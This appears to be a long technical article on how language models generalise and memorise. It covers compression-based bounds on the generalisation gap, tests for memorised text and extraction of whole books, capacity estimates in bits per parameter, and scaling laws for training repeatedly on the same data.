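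The formula also leaves out the bias-variance tradeoff. Classical variance depends on both model size and the amount of data, but the formula's data term is the same for a model of any size. At a fixed *D*, a larger *N* always lowers the predicted loss, so the formula can't represent overfitting caused by excessive model size. Its good fit to single-pass training runs is evidence only that such overfitting was too small to notice in those runs.

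### Why a short description limits the gap

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, split the expected loss differently, into the irreducible loss, the amount by which the training loss exceeds it, and the generalisation gap. They reason that the gap must be shrinking at least as fast as the rest, because it has not come to dominate the loss as models grow. They aim to use compression to prove a limit on the gap.

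If the examples are independent and the loss is between 0 and 1, a model chosen before the data are collected is unlikely to do much better on *n* training examples than it would in general. The probability that its training loss is more than *ε* below its true loss is at most exp(−2*nε*²). But training searches through many models, and the more it searches, the more likely it is to find one that fits the training data by luck.

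Now fix a code for describing models before looking at the data. At most 2^*L* models have a description of exactly *L* bits, so the probability that any of them is misleading by more than *ε* is at most 2^*L* × exp(−2*nε*²). Setting this equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for *ε* gives

gap ≤ √[(*L* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*].

For a classifier with a 1,000-bit description and 10,000 training examples, the error rate on new data is, with 99% confidence, at most 19 percentage points above the training error. With a million examples, this gap falls to at most 1.9 points. The formula does not include the number of parameters, so a model with billions of them can have a small guaranteed gap if a short message is enough to reconstruct it. With a suitable code, the same bound covers models of all description lengths at once.

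Language models pose difficulties because tokens in a document are not independent and the cross-entropy loss has no upper limit. If each document counts as one example, modern models have hundreds of times more parameters than examples, and earlier researchers had to compress the models so severely that the models stopped working well.

Finzi and colleagues instead limit a token-by-token gap. They take each context in the training text and ask what the model's expected loss would be if the next token were drawn afresh. To keep the loss finite, they mix the model's predictions with a small amount of uniform guessing. They also round each parameter to *b* bits, which makes the description *bN* bits long. Their bound is

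expected loss ≤ training loss + *C* ln *V* + Σ√*C* + √(2*C*) + rounding cost,

where *C* is the length of the description per training token, approximately (*N*/*D*) × *b* ln 2. *V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, so ln *V* is the loss from guessing uniformly. Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token, √(2*C*) is the price of mixing in the uniform guesses, and the last term is the loss added by rounding.

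In their worked example, the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, each parameter has 3 bits, and there are 20 training tokens per parameter. *C* is then about 1/9, and the four added terms are about 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1, which total about 1.8 nats. With a training loss of about 2 nats, the expected loss is guaranteed to be below 3.8 nats. This is far better than the 10.8 nats of uniform guessing, but the bound is very loose, because the gaps researchers observe after one or a few passes over the data are tiny.

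They evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at the point in training where each had read about 20 tokens per parameter. They left out the largest model because its rounding failed. Both the bound and the training loss it includes improved with model size. Of the terms added to the training loss, only those for Σ and rounding shrank, and they make up a fraction of a nat. The two largest added terms stayed the same because they depend on *C*, which is fixed when the bits per parameter (here 4) and the ratio of tokens to parameters are fixed. Showing that the gap vanishes with scale would require model descriptions whose length grows more slowly than the number of parameters.

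### Requential coding

Instead of encoding every parameter, one can describe how the model was trained. In *prequential coding*, a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender transmits the first batch of training text, compressed using the model's predictions. Both then train on that batch and repeat with the next, so the receiver ends up with the trained model. The message length is the sum of the losses recorded during training. At around 2.9 bits per token and 20 tokens per parameter, the message takes about 58 bits per parameter, more than the 32 bits needed to send each parameter at full precision. Most of the message encodes chance details of wording that the model never learns.

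*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this overhead by training the model on text it generates itself. The code describes this model, called the "student". Another model, the "teacher", trains on real data and guides the student.

1. The sender and the receiver start with identical students and the same seed for generating random numbers.
2. The student generates a numbered list of candidate batches of text. Because of the shared seed, the receiver can produce the same list.
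3. The sender uses the teacher to choose one candidate, by a rule that makes the chosen text statistically equivalent to text drawn from the teacher.
4. The sender transmits only the number of that candidate.
5. Both copies of the student train on the chosen batch, the teacher trains on more real data, and the process repeats.

The receiver never needs the teacher or the real data. The average length of each message is close to the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the teacher's distribution from the student's, a measure of how far their predictions differ. Suppose the student gives each of two possible tokens a probability of 0.5, while the teacher gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Sending a particular token using the student's predictions would take 1 bit, but the divergence is only 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.5), or 0.03 bits. When the student and teacher agree, the divergence is nearly zero,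 however unpredictable the text is. Each message also has an overhead of several bits, which is negligible for a batch of half a million tokens.

Qiu and colleagues compared requential and prequential coding on 100-million-parameter models of text and images. Requential coding used one to two orders of magnitude fewer bits per token. It described language models trained on 20 tokens per parameter in around 1 bit per parameter.

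They then trained models of different sizes and compared the lengths of their descriptions at the same loss. Among models with 14 million to a billion parameters trained on web text, the larger ones had shorter descriptions. A larger model learns more from each token, so it reaches the target loss after fewer corrections from the teacher. This is direct evidence against the classical assumption that adding parameters makes the fitted model more complex, at least for models matched on loss.

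Shorter descriptions also tighten the bound. When every model was trained on 2 billion tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, the guaranteed loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters. When the researchers instead increased the data with model size, at 20 tokens per parameter, the certified gap shrank to 0.26 nats for the largest model. Those models treated each character as a token, so the figure isn't comparable with the 1.8 nats in the earlier example. At about four characters per ordinary token, it would be roughly one nat. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the new bound was also better than one based on 4-bit rounding, even when Qiu and colleagues assumed that rounding did no damage.

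### What the guarantee covers

The certificate applies to the student, which only approximates the teacher, the model trained on real text in the usual way. Some developers train their models on the output of stronger ones, a method called distillation. For a conventionally trained model, however, the result is indirect evidence, because the short description is of a different model that behaves similarly.

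The claim that the gap vanishes with scale is an extrapolation. The researchers set aside the smallest models, fitted a curve to the five largest, and found that description length per parameter fell as a power of model size. If the trend continues, *C* goes to zero and so does the certified gap. But the largest model had a billion parameters, well short of Chinchilla's 70 billion, and nothing in the theory requires the trend to continue. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their version of the argument, which derives the falling complexity from the shape of the training curve without explaining why the curve has that shape.

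The bound may also be much larger than the true gap. A requential code can only grow during training, so it includes information that the student learned early and later forgot. Finding the messages would take an impractical amount of computing, and Qiu and colleagues calculate their length without sending them. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, which only requires that a short code exist.

A more important restriction is that the new data must come from the same distribution as the training data. The token-by-token version is narrower, because it keeps the training contexts and redraws only the token that follows each one. It offers no guarantee for a new kind of document or a mathematics problem unlike any in the corpus. Finzi and colleagues say that the step from single tokens to whole sequences still needs explaining.

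A small average gap does not rule out memorisation either. At one bit per parameter, a billion-parameter model takes a billion bits to describe. A novel of 130,000 tokens, at 3 bits per token, takes about 400,000 bits, so a model could satisfy the bound and still store about 2,500 novels word for word.

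## How memorised text is told apart from general learning

The average gap between training and validation loss cannot show what a model has memorised, so researchers test particular texts. But a model can produce a text without having memorised it. One that can add will complete a sum correctly whether or not the sum was in its corpus, and almost any model of English can finish "the United States of". Memorisation is the information a model holds about a particular training text beyond what general patterns would supply, so every test of it needs an estimate of how well the model would do from those patterns alone.

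*TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that most tests are based on whether the model gives a text a higher probability than some reference would. The choice of reference determines what researchers can mistake for memorisation.

### Extraction from a prefix

The most common test takes 100 tokens from the training data and prompts the model with the first 50. The model continues by greedy decoding, taking the most probable token at every step. Researchers count the passage as extracted if the next 50 tokens match the original exactly. The test has no explicit reference for comparison, so it relies on the assumption that general knowledge of a language would almost never produce such a long match.

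The assumption fails if the prompt gives the text away. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) told the open model Olmo 2 32B Instruct to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from elsewhere, and the model succeeded equally often with both. Under a more serious method, a text counts as memorised if a search can find a shorter prompt that makes the model produce it. With Llama 2 13B, the search found such prompts for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training.

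Testing with short continuations can also overstate memorisation. The same researchers took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from Olmo 2's training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training ended. With 10-token continuations, the 32-billion-parameter model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, but it also reproduced about 1.8% of the newer ones, which it could not have memorised. Anyone testing only the training passages would have counted all 7.54% as memorised. With 50-token continuations, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a passage that turned out to have been in the training data.

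Cooper and colleagues turn this comparison into a formal test. A passage counts as memorised only if the model gives it a higher probability than nearly all the comparison passages. With 999 comparison passages and a tolerated false-positive rate of 1%, at most nine may have a probability at least as high as the candidate's. The guarantee on the false-positive rate assumes that the comparison passages resemble the candidates in everything except having been in the training data. Researchers can only approximate this condition.

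Greedy decoding also misses some memorised text, because a single wrong token counts as a failure. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues instead compute the probability that the model would produce the correct continuation (*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*). This is the product of the 50 token probabilities, so even at 90% per token it is only about 0.5%. The usual threshold for extraction, 0.1%, still requires a geometric average of about 87% per token.

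A model may also have memorised a passage in a slightly different form. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, add up the probabilities of continuations within five token insertions, deletions or substitutions of the original. There are far too many to list, so their algorithm keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step and sums the finished ones that are close enough. The result is a lower bound. For Olmo 2 32B and 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data, they found these extraction rates:

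| | Exact match | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The rate for the same model and texts varies by a factor of four depending on the test. All four rates stayed near zero on passages written after the model was trained.

Exact-matching results also don't always reproduce. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) reports that 10–20% of the sequences earlier researchers had extracted from the Pythia models no longer matched when rechecked. It attributes this to small numerical differences between computers.

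### Models trained with and without the text

The most direct test is to train some models on data that include a text and others on data that leave it out, then compare how well the two groups predict it. Researchers call the difference counterfactual memorisation. Feldman's definition of memorisation for labels uses the same kind of comparison. The test takes a lot of compute because a reliable estimate can require hundreds of models.

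Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use only two models. They split a dataset into random halves, train one model on each half, and use each model as the reference for the other. If a pattern occurs in both halves, both models can learn it, so it gives neither an advantage over the other. As with Feldman's measure, the average advantage across the training data equals the generalisation gap in expectation.

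The comparison counts everything a model learned only from that text, useful or not. If a single document in the corpus explains the rules of a board game, a model trained on it will predict it better than one that was not, even if all it kept was the rules. The comparison also misses memorised text that appears many times in the corpus. Leaving out one copy of the Gettysburg Address makes little difference when thousands of others remain, so the score will be near zero even though the model can recite the speech.

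### Guessing membership from the loss

Membership inference means guessing whether a text was in the training data. The simplest method classifies a text as training data if the model's loss on it is below a cutoff. The cutoff is the same for all texts, however predictable they are. The method can therefore wrongly flag a standard licence notice, which may have a low loss even if the model never trained on that copy, and miss a list of serial numbers, which may have a high loss even after the model has memorised part of it.

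Correctly guessing that a text was in the training data is also weaker evidence of memorisation than extracting the text from the model. Training on a text may lower its loss enough to make the guess possible, even when the model is far from being able to reproduce the text.

### Compression and capacity

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure memorisation in bits. A model that gives a text the probability *p* can be used to compress it to about −log₂ *p* bits. They define the unintended memorisation of a text as

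bits needed with the reference model − bits needed with both models,

where the reference stands for general knowledge of the source. With both models at hand, they use whichever gives the text the higher probability. If a passage takes 150 bits with the reference and 60 with the trained model, the trained model has memorised 90 bits of it. If it takes 170 bits with the trained model, the figure is zero. The answer to "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" has 31 digits, but a reference that can do the arithmetic needs few bits for it, so a model gets no credit for having stored them.

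The accuracy of this test depends on the reference model. If the reference has learned less chemistry than the model being tested, the tested model's general learning about chemistry will look like memorisation. For ordinary text, the researchers used references trained on a larger dataset that included the text in question. Those references may have memorised some of it too, which would hide memorisation in the tested model.

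They avoided the problem by first training small models of the GPT-2 design on random sequences of 64 tokens, with each token drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. No sequence helps to predict another, so a model can lower its loss only by memorising. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704 bits. If a model can compress a sequence to 204 bits, it has stored 500 bits of it.

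For each model, the researchers increased the number of sequences until the total stored stopped rising, and took that maximum as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored 25.1 million bits, the information in 35,700 complete sequences, or about 3.65 bits per parameter. The average over all the models was 3.51 bits with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 with 32-bit ones, so doubling the size of each parameter raised capacity by only 9%. The researchers summarise capacity as 3.6 bits per parameter, which is a lower bound because training may not find the parameters that would store the most.

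Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token. If each token contains around 3 unpredictable bits, that is enough to store about one token in 1,600. This is a long extrapolation, because the models in the random-string experiment had no more than 20 million parameters.

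Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, used the same general method, also on small transformers, and got a much lower estimate of 0.785 bits per parameter. Their models read four tokens and had to learn one random label for each input. A label with 115 possible values carries about 6.8 bits, and the count leaves out whatever the model had to store to tell the inputs apart, whereas the random-string experiment counted every token the model recalled. The two groups' architectures and training schedules also differed, and neither group tested how much each difference matters.

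Measured capacity therefore depends on the model, the training procedure and the kind of data. Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate, made with a different method, of around 2 bits per parameter. At the lowest of these figures, the model with 8 billion parameters could hold 6.3 billion bits, or 0.0004 bits per training token. At any of them, it could store only a tiny part of its corpus.

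### From storing texts to learning patterns

Morris and colleagues then trained models on real web text, again in sequences of 64 tokens, after removing duplicates. Models trained on few sequences memorised them and predicted new text poorly. Once the information in the training set exceeded a model's capacity, which took roughly 100,000 sequences, its loss on new text began to fall and it memorised less of each sequence. The peak of double descent came at the same point. One explanation they offer is that a model without room to store each sequence separately has to store what the sequences share.

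They call this change grokking. The word usually refers to a delay in which a model fits its training examples almost perfectly but does well on new ones only after much more training on the same data. Song and Ye studied the delay using division modulo a prime number, where whole numbers wrap around to 0 when they reach the prime. Modulo 7, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 2 × 5 = 10 and 10 − 7 = 3. They trained each model on half of all the possible divisions and tested it on the other half.

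If models learned the rule only for want of room, a model with enough capacity to store all the training answers would store them first. In the experiments, many small models with more than enough estimated capacity learned the rule without any delay. Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorising and finding the rule. The time to memorise random labels depended on *f*, the fraction of the model's capacity they would fill:

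epochs to memorise ≈ 12.1 × *e*^(11.1*f*).

The model took about 37 epochs to memorise labels that would fill a tenth of its capacity, and about 3,100 epochs to memorise labels that would fill half of it. The same dataset fills less of a larger model's capacity, so a larger model memorises it faster. When memorising becomes quicker than finding the rule, the model memorises first and generalises late.

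The model size at which delays appeared varied with the size at which the two times crossed, though with a consistent offset. The fitted curves also implied that no model of any size would show the delay reliably for primes above about 168, and none did at 197 and 199. So spare capacity does not by itself make a model memorise, at least when the data follow a simple exact rule, which most text does not.

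The web-text experiments also tested extraction. Given the first 32 tokens of a training sequence, models with very small training sets reproduced the rest every time. As the training sets grew, the extraction rate fell, though not to zero, and settled at almost exactly the rate for 10,000 unseen sequences. Morris and colleagues conclude that with enough deduplicated data, all successful extraction comes from generalisation.

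That conclusion does not apply to ordinary corpora. In the Wikipedia comparison, Olmo 2 32B reproduced 50-token continuations from its training data about 18 times as often as unseen ones. Its corpus contained some repeated text, and the continuations were longer. Cooper and colleagues also object that text treated as unseen often has near copies in the training data, which would raise the reproduction rate for that text. They add that a negative result with one extraction procedure has no bearing on a calibrated result with another.

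Membership inference follows a similar course. Morris and colleagues fitted a law for its F1 score, a combined measure of how many members a test finds and how many of its guesses are right. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is what guessing achieves. If *r* is the number of training sequences per parameter and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*), the law is

F1 = ½ [1 + 1.34 σ(−33.14 (*r* − 0.034))].

(The paper prints the ratio inverted and two of the constants swapped. The form given here reproduces the dataset sizes that the paper derives from the law.) The researchers checked the law by training two larger models on datasets chosen to give particular scores.

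| Sequences per parameter | Predicted F1 | 124 million parameters | 1.56 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.049 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 0.110 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The law's predictions are accurate at both ends of the curve but off by up to nine points in the middle, where it is steepest. At 20 tokens per parameter, or 0.31 64-token sequences per parameter, the law predicts a membership inference score of 0.5001. Recent models train on far more tokens per parameter than that, so the loss on an average text should give almost no indication of whether the text was in the corpus. In some of the smaller runs, membership inference scored 0.97 while the extraction rate was zero, which confirms that membership inference detects much weaker traces than extraction does.

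### Whole books within a tiny average

The law and the capacity figures describe average texts, but a model need not spread its capacity evenly. If the model with 8 billion parameters used 1% of its capacity for novels of 400,000 bits each, it could hold about 720 of them word for word, and they would make up 0.0006% of its corpus. *Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar imbalance in fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset), where a few texts account for a disproportionate share of the memorisation.

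Cooper and colleagues looked for stored books in 14 open models. They took 200 titles from Books3, a torrented collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers had used for training. They selected half at random and half deliberately, and included both popular and obscure titles. They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and computed the probability each model assigned to the last 50 tokens given the first 50. *The Great Gatsby* has about 27,000 windows. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that lie in at least one 50-token continuation whose probability reaches a given threshold.

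They also tested the procedure on cases where it should have found no memorised text. For a novel published in 2025, the only continuations that reached a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ were the copyright notice and popular quotations. Microsoft's Phi 4, which had not been trained on whole copyrighted books, could reproduce only widely copied passages from one of the Books3 titles, such as verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama.

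On average, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but effectively all of *1984*. The next table gives the coverage of the first Harry Potter novel and of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, for three models trained on both.

| Model | Book | Probability ≥ 1% | ≥ 10% | ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
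| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the 200 books, like *Sandman Slim*, had coverage below 2% even in Llama 3.1 70B. Size alone does not explain the differences between models. At the usual threshold of 0.1%, Llama 3.1 70B covered 49% of *The Alchemist*, while DeepSeek V1 67B covered 4% and Qwen 2.5 72B covered 6%. Within the Llama family, newer versions usually memorised more than older ones of similar size.

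Low coverage can also reflect a short prompt. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

These measurements give the model real text for every window. To extract the first Harry Potter novel from its opening words alone, the researchers instead let Llama 3.1 70B continue from its own output, 50 tokens at a time. They intervened only at the ends of chapters, where the model tended to stop, by inserting the next chapter heading. The resulting copy of the 304-page book had a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) has since extended this work from open models to commercial ones. Litigants dispute whether a model that contains a book is legally a copy of it, and Cooper and colleagues think their results don't clearly favour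 either side.

Tests that require an exact match miss more memorised text in larger models. In *The Great Gatsby*, Cooper and colleagues found 76 passages that Llama 2 7B had at least a 0.1% chance of producing only if small edits were allowed. For Llama 2 70B there were 1,606, of which 1,289 had no chance of appearing in the exact form tested. Often the only difference was a space after a dash.

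A model can also memorise a passage that it will never produce in practice. Cooper and colleagues compared books in Llama 3.1 70B's training data with later books by the same authors, after removing quotations of older works from the later ones. The highest probability the model gave any 50-token passage in the later books was between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, depending on the author. They counted a passage in the earlier book as memorised if its probability was above that author's maximum, since the author's style doesn't seem to explain the excess. By this standard the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*. But a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to produce reliably. Within 100,000 attempts per passage, one could reliably extract only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* exactly, or 18.7%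 allowing small edits.

The standard uses a single later book for each author, and its false-positive rate is unknown. If an author's later prose happens to be harder to predict, ordinary predictability in the earlier book will be mistaken for memorisation. The evidence is stronger for passages far above the threshold, and 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* is more than five orders of magnitude above it.

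Repeated copies partly explain which text models memorise, since the most memorised books are often popular. Seven large models from several developers had all memorised the same two parts of *Beloved*, both of which contain famous lines. A model may have learned such lines without training on the book.

However, models memorise some texts after very few copies. Eichin and colleagues compared memorised sequences that occurred more than five times in the Pythia models' training data with those that occurred five times or fewer. They split each change in a sequence's loss into the effects of its own copies, of other training text and of weight decay, a standard procedure that steadily shrinks the parameters. Training on other text kept undoing what the models had learned about the frequent sequences, so the models needed repeated copies to retain them. It had almost no net effect on the rare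 sequences. This describes why some rare texts stay memorised, but not what about their wording protects them.

### Memorisation while the validation loss falls

Language models can memorise training text before the validation loss starts to rise, so early stopping may not prevent memorisation. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters repeatedly on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text. They took the first epoch in which the validation perplexity rose as the start of overfitting. Larger models had generally memorised more of the training text before that point.

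They defined memorisation loosely, counting a token as memorised if it was the model's top prediction. They acknowledge that this is the same as accuracy on the training text. A larger model also predicts more tokens correctly in new text, so some of the increase was general learning. Two studies from September 2026 use stricter measures.

Eichin and colleagues tested Pythia models throughout pretraining on sequences that the finished models could complete exactly for 32 tokens, and on control sequences that they could not. In the model with a billion parameters, the losses on the two sets diverged within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, the token the model ranked most likely was correct more than 80% of the time in the memorised sequences, almost twice the rate in the controls. The model's score on a test of basic grammar was only then levelling off, so it was memorising particular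 texts while it was still learning the language.

The sample was small, with 32 sequences in each of four groups. The researchers chose memorised sequences that the finished model could still reproduce, so the sample leaves out any that a model memorised and later forgot. Unlike Tirumala and colleagues, they did not find that larger models memorise faster, but they agree that larger models forget less.

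Ustaomeroglu and colleagues studied fine-tuning, which often runs for several epochs. They trained models on student essays containing names, email addresses and telephone numbers. The models' memorisation of these details grew while the validation loss was still falling, and kept growing until training had run for about ten times as many epochs as the loss took to reach its minimum. Stopping at the minimum therefore prevented much of the memorisation but not all of it.

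One experiment separates memorisation from general learning unusually well. The models had to give a number for each fictional job applicant. A rule they were not told determined the number from details in the applicant's file. When the rule was easy, the models learned it and had memorised almost none of the numbers by the time validation loss reached its minimum. When the rule was too hard to find, they linked the numbers to the applicants' names instead.

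Another experiment shows that a model can memorise some of its training examples while the validation loss is still falling. The researchers mixed 20 examples whose answers were random four-digit numbers into a set of 2,000, in which the other answers could be worked out from the applicants' files. When they trained a model on the 20 alone, the validation loss was lowest after one epoch, because there was nothing general to learn. In the mixture, the 20 were too few to affect the average validation loss, which kept falling for several more epochs as the model learned from the ordinary examples. Early stopping therefore let the model train on the random numbers several more times, and it memorised them far more thoroughly than the model trained on them alone did.

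The models did not need to store those numbers to do well on the rest. When the researchers added a penalty for giving a token a much higher probability than the reference model did, memorisation of the 20 numbers fell almost to the level of an untrained model, while the loss on new examples rose by only a few thousandths of a nat. The penalty also removed most of the memorised personal details from the models fine-tuned on essays, with little harm to performance. The reference model, trained on other data, was enough to pick out many of the useless details, whereas Feldman's argument assumes that a learner cannot tell them from useful ones.

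## What happens when a model reads the same text many times

Language models overfit in the textbook sense when they train for many epochs on a small corpus. Their validation loss reaches a minimum and then rises. The one-pass argument doesn't apply after the first epoch, because the parameters already depend on every batch.

Developers could mostly avoid repeating text while they had more of it than they had the computing power to process. *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues) cites estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year while the computing power spent on pretraining quadruples. If developers enlarge models and corpora in equal proportion, quadrupling the computing power doubles the text they need. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens. Some developers were already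 using a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, which would exceed that stock in under five years if it doubled annually.

### Fresh and reused examples

Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, measured the cost of reuse by training pairs of image classifiers. One of each pair trained on 50,000 images for 100 epochs. The other took the same number of steps on 5 million different images, using each once. The standard dataset they were imitating is too small for this, so they used a generative model to produce millions of similar images. They then split the test error in an unusual way:

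test error with reused images = test error with fresh images + cost of reuse.

Error here means one minus the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. In 500 randomly chosen network designs, the errors with fresh and reused images were often within 3% of each other. The comparison stopped once the classifier with reused images had a training error below 1%. After that, it had almost nothing left to learn from its 50,000 images, while the classifier with fresh images could keep improving.

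Reusing training data can do little harm even when the generalisation gap is large. Suppose a classifier trained repeatedly on the same images makes errors on 1% of them and on 15% of test images. If an otherwise identical classifier trained without reusing images also makes errors on 15% of test images, reuse did not increase the test error, despite the 14-point gap.

However, the test *loss* of the two classifiers diverged drastically, because the one that reused images became overconfident. Giving the correct label a probability of 0.9 on each of ten images produces an average error of 0.1 and a loss of 0.11 nats. Giving it 0.9999 on nine images and 0.0001 on the tenth leaves the average error at 0.1 but raises the loss to 0.92. Researchers usually judge pretrained language models by their loss, so the reassuring part of the experiment may not apply to text. Reuse also did more harm when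 samples were small.

### What a repeated token is worth

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* reports on more than 400 models with up to 8.7 billion parameters. When the largest model was trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens, its final validation loss was only 0.5% higher than when it was trained for one epoch on 178 billion tokens.

The researchers assumed that each repetition of a corpus is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. Adding up the repetitions gives, to a close approximation, the number of fresh tokens that would have been equally useful:

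*D*′ = *U* + *U* *R*\* (1 − *e*^(−*R*/*R*\*)).

*U* is the number of unique tokens, *R* is the number of epochs after the first, and *R*\* is a constant, estimated at 15.4 from 182 training runs. With that value, each repetition adds about 6% less to *D*′ than the one before. The predicted loss comes from the Chinchilla formula, with *D*′ in place of the number of training tokens and a similar discount for parameters beyond the number that suits the corpus.

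For a corpus of 100 billion unique tokens, the formula gives:

| Epochs | Tokens processed | Effective tokens | Value of a token in the last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion | 1.00 |
| 4 | 400 billion | 373 billion | 0.85 |
| 16 | 1.6 trillion | 1.06 trillion | 0.39 |
| 40 | 4 trillion | 1.52 trillion | 0.08 |
| 100 | 10 trillion | 1.64 trillion | 0.002 |

Training for four epochs is nearly as good as training once on four times as much text. With a dataset of 100 billion tokens, going from 40 epochs to 100 means processing another 6 trillion tokens, but it helps only as much as adding about 120 billion new ones. However many times the model reads the dataset, the benefit never exceeds that of reading 1.64 trillion tokens of new text once.

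The formula cannot predict a rising loss, because *D*′ increases with every epoch. The researchers observed rising losses but left most such runs out of the fit. They reasoned that a developer can always stop training early or use a smaller model, and they expected the rise to be prevented by better regularisation, which means any change to training that discourages a model from fitting peculiarities of its sample. In their experiments, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters that were trained for 44 epochs ended with a much higher loss than the formula predicted.

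### When more epochs raise the loss

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 150-million-parameter model for 100 epochs on 75 million tokens of web text (*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*). Its validation loss fell to a minimum of 4.015 nats at epoch 16, then kept rising, eventually to well above its level after one epoch.

This model was much closer to being able to store its corpus than large language models are. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity was 540 million bits. Its loss of 4.015 nats per token equals 5.8 bits, so the information in the corpus that the model could not predict came to about 430 million bits. By a similar estimate, Chinchilla could store a fourteenth of the unpredictable information in its corpus.

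The best number of epochs varies a great deal between experiments:

| Study | Parameters | Unique tokens | Epochs at lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 146 million | 100 million | 59 |
| Chen and colleagues | 150 million | 75 million | 16 |
| Kim and colleagues | 150 million | 200 million | 8 |
| Kim and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 200 million | 4 |

The first three models are almost the same size, so differences in training must account for much of the variation. For example, Kim and colleagues used a learning rate five times Chen and colleagues', which probably made validation loss reach its minimum sooner. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) found minima after roughly 9 to 14 epochs on 10 to 100 million tokens, with larger models reaching theirs sooner.

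Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, propose a formula in which repetition can do harm. In its simplest form it is

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/(*U*(1 + *R*))^β + *P* × *R* × *N*/*U*,

where *N* is again the number of parameters. The third term counts repeated tokens as if they were fresh, and the last adds a penalty for overfitting. As epochs accumulate, the third term shrinks more and more slowly while the penalty keeps growing, so the loss eventually rises. The penalty is larger for bigger models and smaller corpora. The researchers fitted the formula to models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained for up to 16 epochs on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens.

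They also tested the new formula against the 2023 one, using 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of computation. The model chosen with the 2023 formula had 950 million parameters, trained for seven epochs, and reached a perplexity of 19.3. The model chosen with the new formula had 2.2 billion parameters, trained for three epochs, and reached 17.7.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found almost the same penalty by comparing repeated runs directly with runs on fresh text. In models with 23 to 361 million parameters, repetition increased the loss by about 0.02 × *z*^1.07 bits per byte of text, where *z* = *R* × *N*/*U*. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. But they could also compare some repeated runs with a single epoch on the same amount of text, and about a quarter of those repeated runs ended with a higher loss, which the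 2023 formula rules out.

The ratio *z* helps explain why overfitting is obvious in small experiments and hard to notice in large ones. Four epochs on a corpus with 20 unique tokens per parameter give *z* = 3/20, or 0.15, and an extra loss of about 0.003 bits per byte. For comparison, a loss of 2 nats per token is roughly 0.65 bits per byte. In the run that reached its minimum at epoch 16, *z* was 30 at that epoch. Chinchilla is nearly 200 times the size of the largest model Chai and Xiong used to fit the formula, so applying it to a model that large is an extrapolation.

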